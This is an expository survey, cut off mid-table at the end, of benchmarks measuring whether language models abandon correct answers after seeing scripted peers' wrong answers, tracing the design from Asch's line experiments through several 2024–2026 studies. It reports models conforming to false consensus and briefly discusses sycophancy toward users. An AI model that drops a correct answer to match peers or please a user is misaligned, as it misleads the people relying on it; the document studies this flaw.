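# Benchmarks for peer influence and herding in chatbots: how they are built and what they measure

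## What a peer-influence test is and where the design comes from

A peer-influence test measures whether a language model changes its answer to a question after seeing others' answers. The others may be people, other models, or names the experimenter made up. Researchers call the change conformity, a term from social psychology, or herding, which in economics means that people copy earlier choices instead of using their own judgment. Researchers broadly agree that models often change their answers, but they disagree about why, especially about whether a changed answer reflects a changed belief or only the layout of the test's text.

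In one complete trial, the experimenter asks a model which planet takes the least time to circle the sun: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth. The model correctly answers B. The experimenter then asks the same question in a new conversation, but adds six lines between the question and the request for an answer. They read "Participant 1: C", "Participant 2: C", and so on through Participant 6. This time the model answers C.

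The model under test is the *target model* and the six participants are its *peers*. B is the target model's *answer alone*, and C, the answer the peers promote, is the *pushed answer*. The peers in this example do not exist, since the experimenter typed all six lines. Prompts in actual studies can be just as simple. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses one that lists seven participants who all answer C and tells the target model to reply with a single letter. The experimenter asks many questions and, among those the target model answered correctly alone, measures the share on which it then gives the peers' wrong answer. That share is the *conformity rate*, the most common of several scores.

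The result matters because developers now build systems in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Such a panel is useful only to the extent that its members catch each other's mistakes, and a member that abandons a right answer to match wrong peers makes the panel worse. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). A unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of correct answers to broad multiple-choice questions, and 71.0% when the model had to recall a fact in its own words. The study also counts cases in which correct peers lead a model to fix its own mistake. Both measures are needed because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on conformity but be useless on a panel.

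### Asch's line experiments

The design is about seventy years old and comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College who wanted to know what people do when a group contradicts something they can plainly see. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account. A group of male college students sat in a classroom and matched the length of a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in seating order. All but one of them were confederates following a script. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

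On six of the 18 trials, the confederates answered correctly to keep the subject's trust. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They spoke firmly but did not argue, and they had been told not to look surprised when the subject disagreed.

A control group of 37 other students judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without knowing what anyone else had chosen. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes, and the group's error rate was 0.7%. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority gave wrong answers on 36.8% of critical trials.

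Accounts of this result give figures from 32% to 37%, mostly because they count errors differently or draw on different series of experiments. The 36.8% figure counts every error. On half the critical trials, the majority picked the worse of the two wrong lines, and some subjects then chose the other wrong line, usually as a compromise between the group's answer and what they saw. Asch counted 50 such answers. Without them, 492 of 1,476 answers match the majority exactly, which is 33.3%, the figure most comparable to a model's conformity rate. The 32% figure comes from a smaller series of 50 subjects that Asch reported in 1951, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* uses it as the human baseline for its models. Textbook accounts sometimes confuse the two series. For example, Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, in *Conformity*, attribute the 32% to the 123 subjects of the later series.

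These figures vary with the period and the conditions of the experiment. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, gathered 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with five confederates and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also cite an average of 25% over 44 strict replications. Whether a model conforms "more than people do" therefore depends a good deal on which people it is compared with. Independence was also the usual response in Asch's experiment. About a quarter of his subjects never gave way, and Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, point out that subjects resisted about twice for every time they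 conformed.

The experiment was convincing because the task was so easy. If Asch had asked hard questions, a wrong answer could have been the subject's own mistake. People judging these lines alone almost never erred, so nearly every error in the group condition was due to the group. The pattern of errors supports this. On the neutral trials, where the majority was right, the 123 subjects made three mistakes in 738 judgments. When the majority chose the less wrong of the two wrong lines, subjects made 283 errors, and all of them matched the majority's choice.

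Researchers who test models try to get the same guarantee by keeping only the questions that the target model answers correctly on its own. This guarantee is weaker because Asch's subjects could see the right line, while a model may have guessed. A model that knows the answer to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest will get about 70% right, so one in seven of its right answers is luck. Very little peer pressure is needed to change an answer that was a guess.

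Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, also reported that the effect depended on the make-up of the group. One opponent had little effect, two brought the error rate to 13.6%, three brought it to 31.8%, and further opponents added little. When subjects had an ally who gave the correct answer, they erred only a fourth as often as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's, so part of the ally's effect came from breaking the unanimity and not from evidence about the lines. When the ally joined the majority halfway through, subjects' errors jumped to about the level of those who had never had an ally. Tests on models use nearly the same variations, typically changing the number of peers and whether one of them dissents.

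### Why people went along

Asch interviewed every subject afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had decided that the group was right. Some suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Others thought the disagreement was a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. The same wrong answer could therefore come from a changed judgment, fear of standing out, or a guess about what the experiment was for.

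*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave the field the terms it still uses. *Informational influence* occurs when a person treats what others report as evidence about reality. *Normative influence* occurs when a person conforms to others' expectations to win acceptance or avoid disapproval. The two commonly occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a person can repeat a group's view without believing it, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

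To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard changed Asch's experiment in steps. In one version, the subject sat in a room with three confederates. In another, partitions separated the subjects, who each answered by pressing a button and saw lamps showing what the other three had supposedly chosen. An assistant controlled the lamps from a hidden switchboard, so this version needed no confederates. Some of these anonymous subjects were also told that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Others wrote down their own answer before the lamps lit up. Each subject faced 24 critical trials.

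| Condition in Deutsch and Gerard | Mean errors toward the group | Share of 24 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face to face | 7.08 | 30% |
| Anonymous, lamps only | 5.92 | 25% |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 12.47 | 52% |
| Anonymous, own answer written first, then erased | 3.90 | 16% |
| Anonymous, own answer written first on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 6% |

Anonymity reduced the errors, but most of them remained, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat others' judgments as more or less trustworthy information even when nobody is there to disapprove. They compared this with a person who judges two lines and then learns that a reliable measuring instrument gives a different result. The reading might well change the person's mind, but it would be odd to call that social pressure. The remaining errors are not a pure measure of informational influence, though, because Deutsch and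 Gerard reported that some subjects did not understand that they were anonymous.

The prize more than doubled the errors, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to normative influence. The questionnaires favour this explanation over the alternative that subjects gave their peers' answers more weight as evidence because peers with tickets at stake seemed to be more careful judges. Seven of the fifteen subjects in the prize condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the group without being prompted, and nobody in the plain anonymous condition did.

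A person's motive for giving an answer is separate from whether they end up believing it. Herbert Kelman drew the usual distinction in 1958. *Public compliance* means that someone says what the group says but privately still disagrees. *Private acceptance* means that their opinion has changed and persists when the group is gone. Kelman also described an intermediate process, identification, in which a person adopts a view for the sake of a relationship and holds it as long as the relationship matters. Informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, as the BCcampus psychology textbook *Influencing and Conforming* explains, whereas normative influence can stop at compliance. An experimenter can check this in people by asking again later and in private, but it is much less clear what the private setting would be for a model.

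### When following others is reasonable

Economists have explained herding without assuming that anyone fears disapproval. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described what is now called an *information cascade*. People choose between two options one after another. Each has a private clue, which is right with some probability above one half, and sees what the earlier people chose but not their clues. Suppose the first two both choose A. The third person, whose own clue favours B, reasons that two clues for A outweigh one for B, and chooses A. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. From the third person on, the choices carry no new information, because each person would choose A whatever their own clue.

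If each clue is right 70% of the time, and people follow their own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced, the line settles on the wrong option with probability 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%, however long it grows and even though each person behaves sensibly. A majority vote of five people who chose independently would be wrong about as often, and a vote of a hundred would almost never be wrong. The Music Lab experiment found something like this cascade among thousands of real listeners, who chose songs after seeing what earlier listeners had downloaded.

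In a peer-influence test, six matching answers can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the peers reached them. If the peers answered independently and each is usually right, a target model that is unsure should follow them. If the other five copied the first, there is only one answer to weigh. A list of answer letters alone doesn't show whether the peers answered independently.

### What is different about a model

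A person in Asch's room announced one answer per trial, and the experimenter could only guess how close the decision had been. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the reply is a single letter, the experimenter can read off how likely A, B, C and D each were. If the network gives option *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

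where *T*, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability spreads over the options. There are two common ways to get from these probabilities to an answer. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that the same prompt can yield different answers.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects what counts as conformity. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 50% and C 40% when asked alone, but 44% and 46% with peers in the prompt. Under greedy decoding, the answer flips from B to C, although the probabilities have barely moved. On another question, B falls from 97% to 55%, a far larger shift, but the greedy answer is still B. With sampling, the answer can change even when the probabilities don't. If the model's probabilities without peers are 50%, 40%, 6% and 4%, two draws from the same prompt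 will differ 58% of the time.

Repetition gets around both problems. Each new conversation can start with no trace of the previous one, so an experimenter can ask the model the same question a hundred times without peers and a hundred times with them. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) samples a single question repeatedly and compares the spread of answers before and after the model has seen a false consensus. It finds that frontier models do conform, and the comparison also measures the size of the shift. The method works even when a provider does not disclose token probabilities, or when the model reasons at length before answering, so that its decision cannot be read from a single token.

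An experimenter can use a model as its own control and wipe its history between questions. Asch's subjects remembered earlier trials, and he had to use different people as his control group. Of his 123 subjects, 101 stayed in the same half of the error scale (zero to two errors, or three to six) from the first nine trials to the second nine. Asch could not tell whether this reflected their character or a course they felt bound to once they had taken it. If the experimenter keeps the answer a model gave alone in the conversation and then adds the peers, the trial resembles the versions of Deutsch and Gerard's experiment in which subjects wrote down their own answers first. There is no reason to expect the same score as when the history is wiped.

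Finally, a model's peers reach it only as text, without facial expressions or a shared room where disagreeing could be embarrassing. The nearest human case is the panel of lamps, but even there the subjects believed that people were pressing the buttons. In a prompt, six peers who say C also put the letter C in the text six times shortly before the model must answer with a letter. Asch's subjects could tell the social fact from the physical stimulus fairly easily, but a model receives both as the same string of characters. One therefore can't tell from a raised conformity rate alone whether the peers' agreement or the repeated letter caused it.

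### Peer influence and sycophancy

Peer influence is easily confused with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. In a typical sycophancy test, the user says "I think the answer is C" or objects to a correct answer, and the experimenter checks whether the model gives in. The model is there to serve the user, and developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which can reward agreement directly. Peers are third parties who do not rate the reply and may never read it.

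In practice, peer influence is hard to distinguish from the user's influence because the peers' answers usually arrive inside the user's own message. A target model that picks C may be following six participants, or it may be treating the list as a hint from the user who pasted it in. An experimenter can separate the two influences by having the user and the participants favour different wrong answers. If the right answer is B, the user leans towards A and all six participants say C, then an answer of A suggests the user's influence, C suggests the participants' influence, and B suggests that the model followed neither.

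## The case that these tests measure conformity to a group

A model that changes its answer may have given way to a group, much as Asch's subjects did. Supporters of this reading argue that models learned from human writing how people behave in groups, and that a model repeats this behaviour, without the human motive of fearing disapproval, when a prompt places it among other participants. If they are right, conformity should depend on things that matter in human groups, such as whether the peers agree, how they speak, whether they have been right before and which side they are on. These factors should matter even when the peers' favoured answer appears in the prompt the same number of times.

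### Agreement, tone and difficulty

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, adapted Asch's classroom experiment into a written dialogue. The prompt describes an experiment with K participants, the last of whom is the target model, and instructs the model to answer from its own knowledge. An "Organiser" then asks the question, and Participants 1 to K−1 all give the same wrong answer before the model answers. K ranged from 2 to 10, so the model faced one to nine peers. In one example, a model that had correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge switched to King's College after the other participants chose it.

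The study, published in its final form in 2025, tested small open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2 families on four sets of factual questions and two sets of opinion questions. For each group size, Zhu and colleagues reported a *conformity level*, the share of questions on which the model's final answer is the peers' answer, and a *resistance level*, the share on which the model keeps the answer it gave alone. They kept only the factual questions that the model had answered correctly alone, so on those questions the conformity level equals the conformity rate. As the number of peers grew, the chat version of Llama 3 conformed more and resisted less on all six sets. On two of the factual sets it also gave many answers that were neither correct nor the peers' answer, so agreement with the peers accounts for only some of its errors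 there.

To test whether the long dialogue had simply confused the model, the researchers ran the same dialogue with peers whose wrong answers they drew at random, so that no majority formed. Adding more of these peers had little effect on Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, whereas adding peers who agreed with each other lowered it sharply. The length of the dialogue, its framing as an experiment and the mere presence of wrong answers therefore can't explain the drop.

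This result fits the social reading, since unanimity also mattered a great deal in Asch's experiments. But with nine peers and three wrong options, a unanimous group also repeats one letter nine times in the prompt, while a divided group gives each wrong letter about three times. The control can't separate the effect of nine speakers agreeing from the effect of repeating one letter, and the study's own analysis of the model's attention pointed to the repeated letters.

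The results on tone are harder to attribute to repetition, because the peers' answer appears equally often whatever the phrasing. The peers either gave only their answer, added a neutral phrase such as "I think it is", sounded confident, or hedged. All four models conformed more to neutral phrasing than to bare answers, and more still to confident peers. Hedging lowered conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, as one would expect with people, but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. The models were clearly reacting to more than the answer letter. This doesn't show that the reaction was social, because a speaker who sounds certain is also more likely to be right.

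Llama 3 also tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity level across the 57 subjects in MMLU. On individual questions, the models rarely conformed when they had assigned their first answer a high probability. People, too, conform more on harder tasks.

However, the researchers' selection of questions probably produced some of this correlation. Lucky guesses pass the selection along with real knowledge, and they are both easy to overturn and much more common in hard subjects. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know, lucky guesses make up about 6% of its right answers in a subject where it scores 85%, but half of them where it scores 40%.

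Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of a dissenter by adding one more peer, a "devil's advocate", who gave a different wrong answer. They took the idea from the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 study of group decisions. Conformity on MMLU fell substantially in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two models that had conformed most, and less in the other two. On the social reading, conformity fell because the dissenter broke the group's unanimity, just as Asch's subjects conformed less when a dissenter chose an even worse line.

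This explanation is less convincing because a follow-up experiment found a similar effect with no group, and so no majority to break. A single user expressed a wrong belief about a trivia question, and the chat version of Llama 3 agreed 25.2% of the time. When the user named two wrong answers, joined by "or", agreement fell to 12.4%. The second answer may have drawn some of the model's probability away from the first, or made the user seem less sure.

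The study also compared each chat model with its base version, which has had no training as an assistant and only continues text. The base versions conformed more in all four families, which counts against the idea that models conform because developers trained them to please people. Models may have learned conformity from human writing, but the result fits equally well with a simple tendency to continue patterns. Zhu and colleagues left open whether models conform for the reasons people do or only because they are unsure.

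### Peers with a track record

People are more willing to follow a group that has been right before. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm that gives the peers a history. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Some have answers that one can work out, such as who holds which present after a series of swaps. Others call for a judgment about language, such as which of two sentences is sarcastic. Six scripted peers, named Mary, John, George, Tom, Tony and Jack, answer in varied phrases before the target model does. The benchmark puts each question to the model under five protocols:

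- *Raw*: the model sees only the question, which gives the answer alone.
- *Correct Guidance*: all six peers give the correct answer, and then the model answers.
- *Wrong Guidance*: all six peers give the same wrong answer, and then the model answers. This is the ordinary Asch trial.
- *Trust*: the prompt begins with five earlier questions, which all six peers answered correctly. On the current question they all give the same wrong answer, and then the model answers.
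- *Doubt*: the peers were all wrong on the five earlier questions. On the current one they all give the correct answer, and then the model answers.

The prompt doesn't indicate which of the earlier answers were right, so the model has to judge the peers' record for itself. Each earlier question also has an answer labeled "You", as if the target model had given it. Weng and colleagues wrote these answers, which are always correct.

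The benchmark's "conformity rate" is broader than the one defined earlier. Under Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, it is the *harmful revision rate*, which counts every question that the model answered correctly alone and then got wrong, whichever wrong answer it gave. Under Correct Guidance, it is the *beneficial revision rate*, the share of questions answered wrongly alone that the model then gets right. BenchForm also has an *independence rate*, the share of questions answered correctly alone that the model still answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt. The table gives the results for the largest model in each of five series, with parameter counts in billions (B) where these are public.

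| Model | Beneficial revision, Correct Guidance | Harmful revision, Wrong Guidance | Harmful revision, Trust | Harmful revision, Doubt | Independence rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% | 28.6% |
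| Gemma 2 27B | 67.7% | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% | 28.0% |
| Average | 48.3% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |

Weng and colleagues concluded that a model's relationship with its peers matters. On average, wrong peers did more harm after a run of right answers (Trust) than with no history, and correct peers did even more harm after a run of wrong answers (Doubt). A longer history strengthened the effect. As the number of earlier questions rose from one to five, Llama 3 70B's harmful revision rate rose from 33.9% to 44.4% under Trust. GPT-4o's rate rose from 17.8% to 26.6% under Doubt but barely changed under Trust.

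The size of the majority mattered more. When only three of the six peers agreed, GPT-4o's rate fell from 37.9% to 17.3% under Trust and from 26.6% to 11.5% under Doubt. But a single dissenter with the right answer raised Llama 3.1 405B's rate under Trust from 15.3% to 29.7%, and Qwen2 72B showed a similar rise. This may be a sensible response to the dissenter's record. To build the smaller majorities, the researchers also reversed the dissenter's history, so the one peer who now gave the right answer had been wrong on every earlier question, which is a reason to doubt any answer that peer supports.

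Calling all of this conformity is misleading, because a harmful revision under Doubt means that the model rejected the answer all six peers gave. The scripted "You" lines suggest a simpler explanation than learned distrust. "You" always gives the same answer as the peers in the Trust history and a different one in the Doubt history. A model that only continued this pattern would agree with the peers under Trust and disagree under Doubt, without any view of their reliability. The speed of the effect also supports this explanation. A single earlier question gives little basis for trust but is enough to set an example, and Llama 3 70B's rate under wrong peers rose from 14.7% with no history to 33.9% after just one.

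The pattern is especially visible in a two-option task, picking which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. Llama 3.1 70B was right 74.3% of the time alone and 0.3% of the time under Doubt (one question out of 300). Guessing would have given about 50%. The model almost always rejected its peers' correct answer. If it had merely ignored them as unreliable, it should have scored about as well as it did alone.

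Copying the repeated answer doesn't explain everything either. It should have pulled models towards their peers' answer, but even with no history, Llama 3.1 70B tended to move away from it. The model's accuracy over the whole benchmark was 64.1% alone, 45.4% with six correct peers and 73.7% with six wrong ones. On a set of yes-or-no puzzles about following directions, the three figures were 57.7%, 8.3% and 96.7%. Psychologists call moving away from a group's answer anticonformity, and it is still a reaction to the group, though the model may instead have processed six identical answers as a sign of a trick question. Weng and colleagues reported that every model tended to conform, but they based this on the absolute change in accuracy, which doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

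Some of the revisions probably had nothing to do with the peers. Llama 3 70B lost 14.7% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 63.4%, so it must have corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers while all six peers were wrong. Since the models sampled their answers, much of this could be chance. Asking the model again without showing it anyone else's answer would have shown how much.

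The researchers also asked the models why they had changed their answers. Llama 3 70B cited the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. This gap is far larger than any difference in how often the two models changed their answers, so the explanations reflect how each model describes itself more than what caused the change. Weng and colleagues describe their protocols as a "necessary, yet not sufficient" test of conformity.

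### The same answers from different groups

*LLMs Trust Their Own* comes closer to isolating the source of an answer. The study tests 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all at least a year and a half old. Its nine tasks include science exams, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's experiment that uses equals signs to make the lines. The target model first answers each question alone, and the study keeps only the questions it gets right. In a new conversation, the model sees the same question with the answers of seven scripted peers, who all choose the same wrong letter and give no reasons. The conformity rate with unlabelled peers was 13.3%.

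The researchers then sorted the participants into groups. In the prompt, they assigned the target model to one group and wrote a group name beside each peer's number, as in "Participant 3 (Group Green): C". They used three kinds of groups. In the first, the model belonged to Group Blue and the others to Blue or Green, with no explanation of what the colours meant. This follows psychology's classic *minimal group* experiments, which showed that people favour their own side even when the division is arbitrary. The second kind divided AI assistants from humans, and the third divided the target model's own family from GPT models. A majority from the target model's own group is an *in-group* majority, and one from the other group is an *out-group* majority.

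| Kind of group | Conformity to an in-group majority | Conformity to an out-group majority | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

This is the best evidence so far that the source of an answer matters. Both columns use the same questions, with the same wrong letter repeated seven times in the same places, and differ only in the group names. A model that reacted only to the repeated letter would score the same in both columns, but these models conformed to their own group more than twice as often as to the other. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is 6.7 to 11.5 points. Swapping the colours changed the results by less than one point, so the words "blue" and "green" don't explain the gap.

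Comparisons with the unlabelled peers are less well controlled, because the labelled prompts also contain an extra sentence and extra words. In these comparisons, an in-group majority raised conformity by about 3.5 points and an out-group majority lowered it by about 5.6. People show the same pattern much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, subjects conformed 58% of the time to their own group and 8% to another. The researchers who tested the models describe the drop as "divergence" from the out-group, but *discounting* would be more accurate, because the models still moved towards the out-group, only less than towards unlabelled participants. They gave the out-group's wrong answer 7.6% of the time on questions they had all solved alone.

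The results also help to separate peer influence from sycophancy. If the models' conformity came mainly from a tendency to agree with people, they should have followed human majorities most closely, but they followed AI majorities more often (17.4% versus 11.8%). Sycophancy also doesn't explain why they followed a green majority less than an unlabelled one. Conformity to humans was close to the rate for unlabelled participants, perhaps because the models treat study participants as human by default.

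The ally results fit the human pattern less well. A correct ally had greatly helped Asch's subjects, but the models' average conformity rate did not change reliably when one of the seven unlabelled peers gave the correct answer, going from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium models gave up the wrong answer mainly when the correct peers neared or reached a majority. This looks more like a response to the number of peers giving each answer than to having an ally.

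The ally's effect also depended on group labels. When the wrong majority came from the target model's own group, a correct ally from that group had no reliable effect, but a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. Hearing the correct answer from the other group could therefore make a model less likely to give it. When the wrong majority came from the other group, a correct ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6% to 5.2%, and one from the other group had no reliable effect. On the social reading, a dissenter from the other group makes the division between the groups more noticeable. A model would behave similarly if it treated the other group's support as evidence against an answer, although the majority results show only that models gave that group less weight.

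All these figures come from prompts that asked for the letter alone. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The rates for in-group and out-group majorities fell to 8.1% and 5.6%, and neither differed significantly from the unlabelled rate. The paper concludes that reasoning neutralizes both group effects, but its direct comparison of the two kinds of majority still shows a gap of 2.4 points (*p* = 0.001), so the group effect became much smaller but did not disappear. The strange effect of an out-group ally mostly disappeared, while a correct in-group ally still helped against an out-group majority. This suggests that group labels matter most when a model answers without reasoning first.

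### Whether a label marks a group or a reliable source

A group label might change a model's answer because it marks the peers as members of the same side, or because it makes their answers seem more or less likely to be right. In the second case, the model would be weighing evidence, and its "conformity" would be close to ordinary judgment.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* includes a relevant experiment in which peers were distinguished by a safety credential instead of a colour. In one version they were "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", and in the other "audited" or "unaudited". The prompt described the target model as having the credential, as lacking it, or not at all. Averaged over both versions, conformity to a unanimous wrong majority was as follows.

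| What the prompt states about the target model | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row most clearly supports the reliability explanation. The target model there belongs to neither group, so loyalty can't explain the 13.4-point difference the credential makes, which is larger than the average gap between in-group and out-group majorities. In the bottom row, the two explanations predict opposite results. A model without the credential followed the certified out-group more often than its own uncertified group, so a label that signals trustworthiness can outweigh membership. The models were also using the label rather crudely, since a safety audit is weak evidence about who can solve a logic puzzle.

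Reliability can't explain the whole table, however. In the right-hand column, the peers always lack the credential, and only the description of the target model changes. Conformity rises from 2.9% to 11.8% when the model is described as lacking the credential too. If this happened only because a model described as uncertified trusts its own answer less, the model should also give in more to certified peers, but in the left-hand column its conformity falls from 23.5% to 18.9%. A match between the model's label and the peers' label therefore seems to raise conformity by itself. The evidence is weaker in the left-hand column, where the results differ between the two versions of the credential. A model described as "unaligned" followed aligned peers less than when the prompt didn't mention its own status, while an "unaudited" one followed audited peers slightly more.

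The result for model families also favours the social reading. Most of the target models are small, and when a majority of GPT models disagrees with a small Llama, it is probably right more often than a majority of other small Llamas would be. Models from the same family are also likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. A model that weighed evidence well would have followed the GPT majority at least as often as a majority from its own family, but these models followed it less than half as often. They may still have been weighing evidence, but badly, for instance by assuming that systems like themselves are more reliable.

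The colour labels may still affect how reliable the answers seem, even though a colour has nothing to do with accuracy. The prompt describes a study that splits its participants into two groups, but gives no reason for the split. A reader might guess that the groups had different instructions or were competing, and might become more suspicious when all seven members of the other group agreed on an answer that looked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how a model represents the sentence that assigns it to a group. The sentence could create something like a sense of belonging, or only a loose association between a label and an expected answer.

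An experimenter could test these possibilities by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided the colours, that both groups saw the same question, and that both had been equally accurate so far. If models still followed their own colour more often, reliability would be a poor explanation. The experimenter could also ask the model how accurate it expects each group to be, and check whether those estimates account for the difference in conformity. These tests may not fully separate the effect of group membership from that of perceived reliability, which is hard to do even with people. According to self-categorization theory, one of the theories behind the study, people expect to agree with members of their own group about the world, so they treat disagreement within the group as a sign that they may be mistaken. Group membership would then influence people partly by making other members'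 answers seem more valid.

Under either explanation, the label experiments show that models respond to who gave an answer as well as to how often it appears. Changing a label moved conformity up or down from the ordinary rate of 13.3%. But every version of the prompt still had seven speakers, so the experiments don't show how much of that 13.3% depends on having a source. Measuring that would require a no-source condition, in which the prompt contains the pushed answer but attributes it to nobody.

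## The case that repeated text explains most of the score

A standard peer-influence prompt names speakers and repeats their answer, so adding speakers also adds repetitions. To measure how much of the effect depends on the speakers, an experimenter has to remove them and keep the repeated answer in the prompt.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, ran this comparison. The harmful revision rate in their *no-source condition* is the *speaker-free floor*. Subtracting the floor from the rate with named peers gives the *source increment*:

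source increment = harmful revision rate with named peers − speaker-free floor

The increment is negative if models give up correct answers less often when the prompt names a speaker.

### The same claim with and without a speaker

In each trial, the model answers the same multiple-choice question twice. The first time, it sees only the question and its options. Hu and Qu take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's first answer, and they choose the most probable wrong option as the pushed answer. They then leave the first answer in the conversation, add six lines that all assert the pushed answer, and ask the question again. Greedy decoding removes chance from the comparison, so any change in the answer comes from what they added.

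The six lines come in four framings:

- *No source*: "The answer is C" appears six times, under a heading that mentions no speaker.
- *People*: the lines read "Person 1: The answer is C" and so on, after a sentence that introduces them as other people's answers.
- *Conversational peers*: the speakers have first names and talk more naturally, as in "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is C".
- *Experts*: the lines read "Expert 1: The answer is C" and so on, after a sentence that introduces a panel of expert professors.

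Two baselines don't suggest any answer to the model. The plain re-ask tells it to double-check its answer, and the neutral filler adds six reminders, such as one to review the question carefully.

Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models from 2024: three sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The 2,500 questions came from seven sets, including school science exams, a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, and four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The harmful revision rates below cover the 6,860 cases in which a model was right in the first reading.

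| What the researchers added | Harmful revision rate | Difference from no source, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain re-ask | 10.3% | −56.2 |
| Neutral filler | 19.7% | −46.8 |
| No source | 66.5% | 0 |
| People | 57.4% | −9.1 |
| Conversational peers | 66.8% | +0.3 |
| Experts | 79.4% | +12.9 |

When the claim had no speaker, the models gave up their correct answers 66.5% of the time, which is the speaker-free floor. The rate fell to 57.4% when "Person 1" to "Person 6" made the claim, a source increment of −9.1 points. It rose to 79.4% when experts made the claim, an increment of +12.9 points. Researchers who used only the expert prompt would report a rate of 79.4% and might attribute all of it to deference, although the floor makes up 84% of it.

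The added lines also helped models correct their mistakes. When all six lines asserted the correct answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes if the lines had no source, 55.5% if they were attributed to people and 78.4% if they were attributed to experts. Compared with no source, attribution to people lowered the rate by 7.6 points and attribution to experts raised it by 15.3 points, which is close to the changes for wrong answers.

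Some of the 66.5% has little to do with the pushed answer. The harmful revision rate counts every change from right to wrong, and the models changed 25.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones even when all six unattributed lines *supported* the correct answers. Inserting the block must therefore change some answers whatever it contains. When the lines supported a wrong answer, though, most changes from right to wrong were to that answer, and its probability rose by an average of 0.79 across those changes from right to wrong.

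The re-ask baseline also depends on the wording of the instruction. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o hard science questions a second time without showing it any peers. It changed 8.8% of its answers when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro questions where five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, 37% of answers changed without any peers. Neither effect is large enough to explain Hu and Qu's floor, but both show that a raw change in answers should be compared with a baseline from the same model and the same questions.

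The average increment for people hides a split between models.

| Model | No source | People | Experts | Increment for people | Increment for experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62.1% | 42.6% | 63.7% | −19.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.3% | 61.3% | 88.3% | −12.0 | +15.0 |
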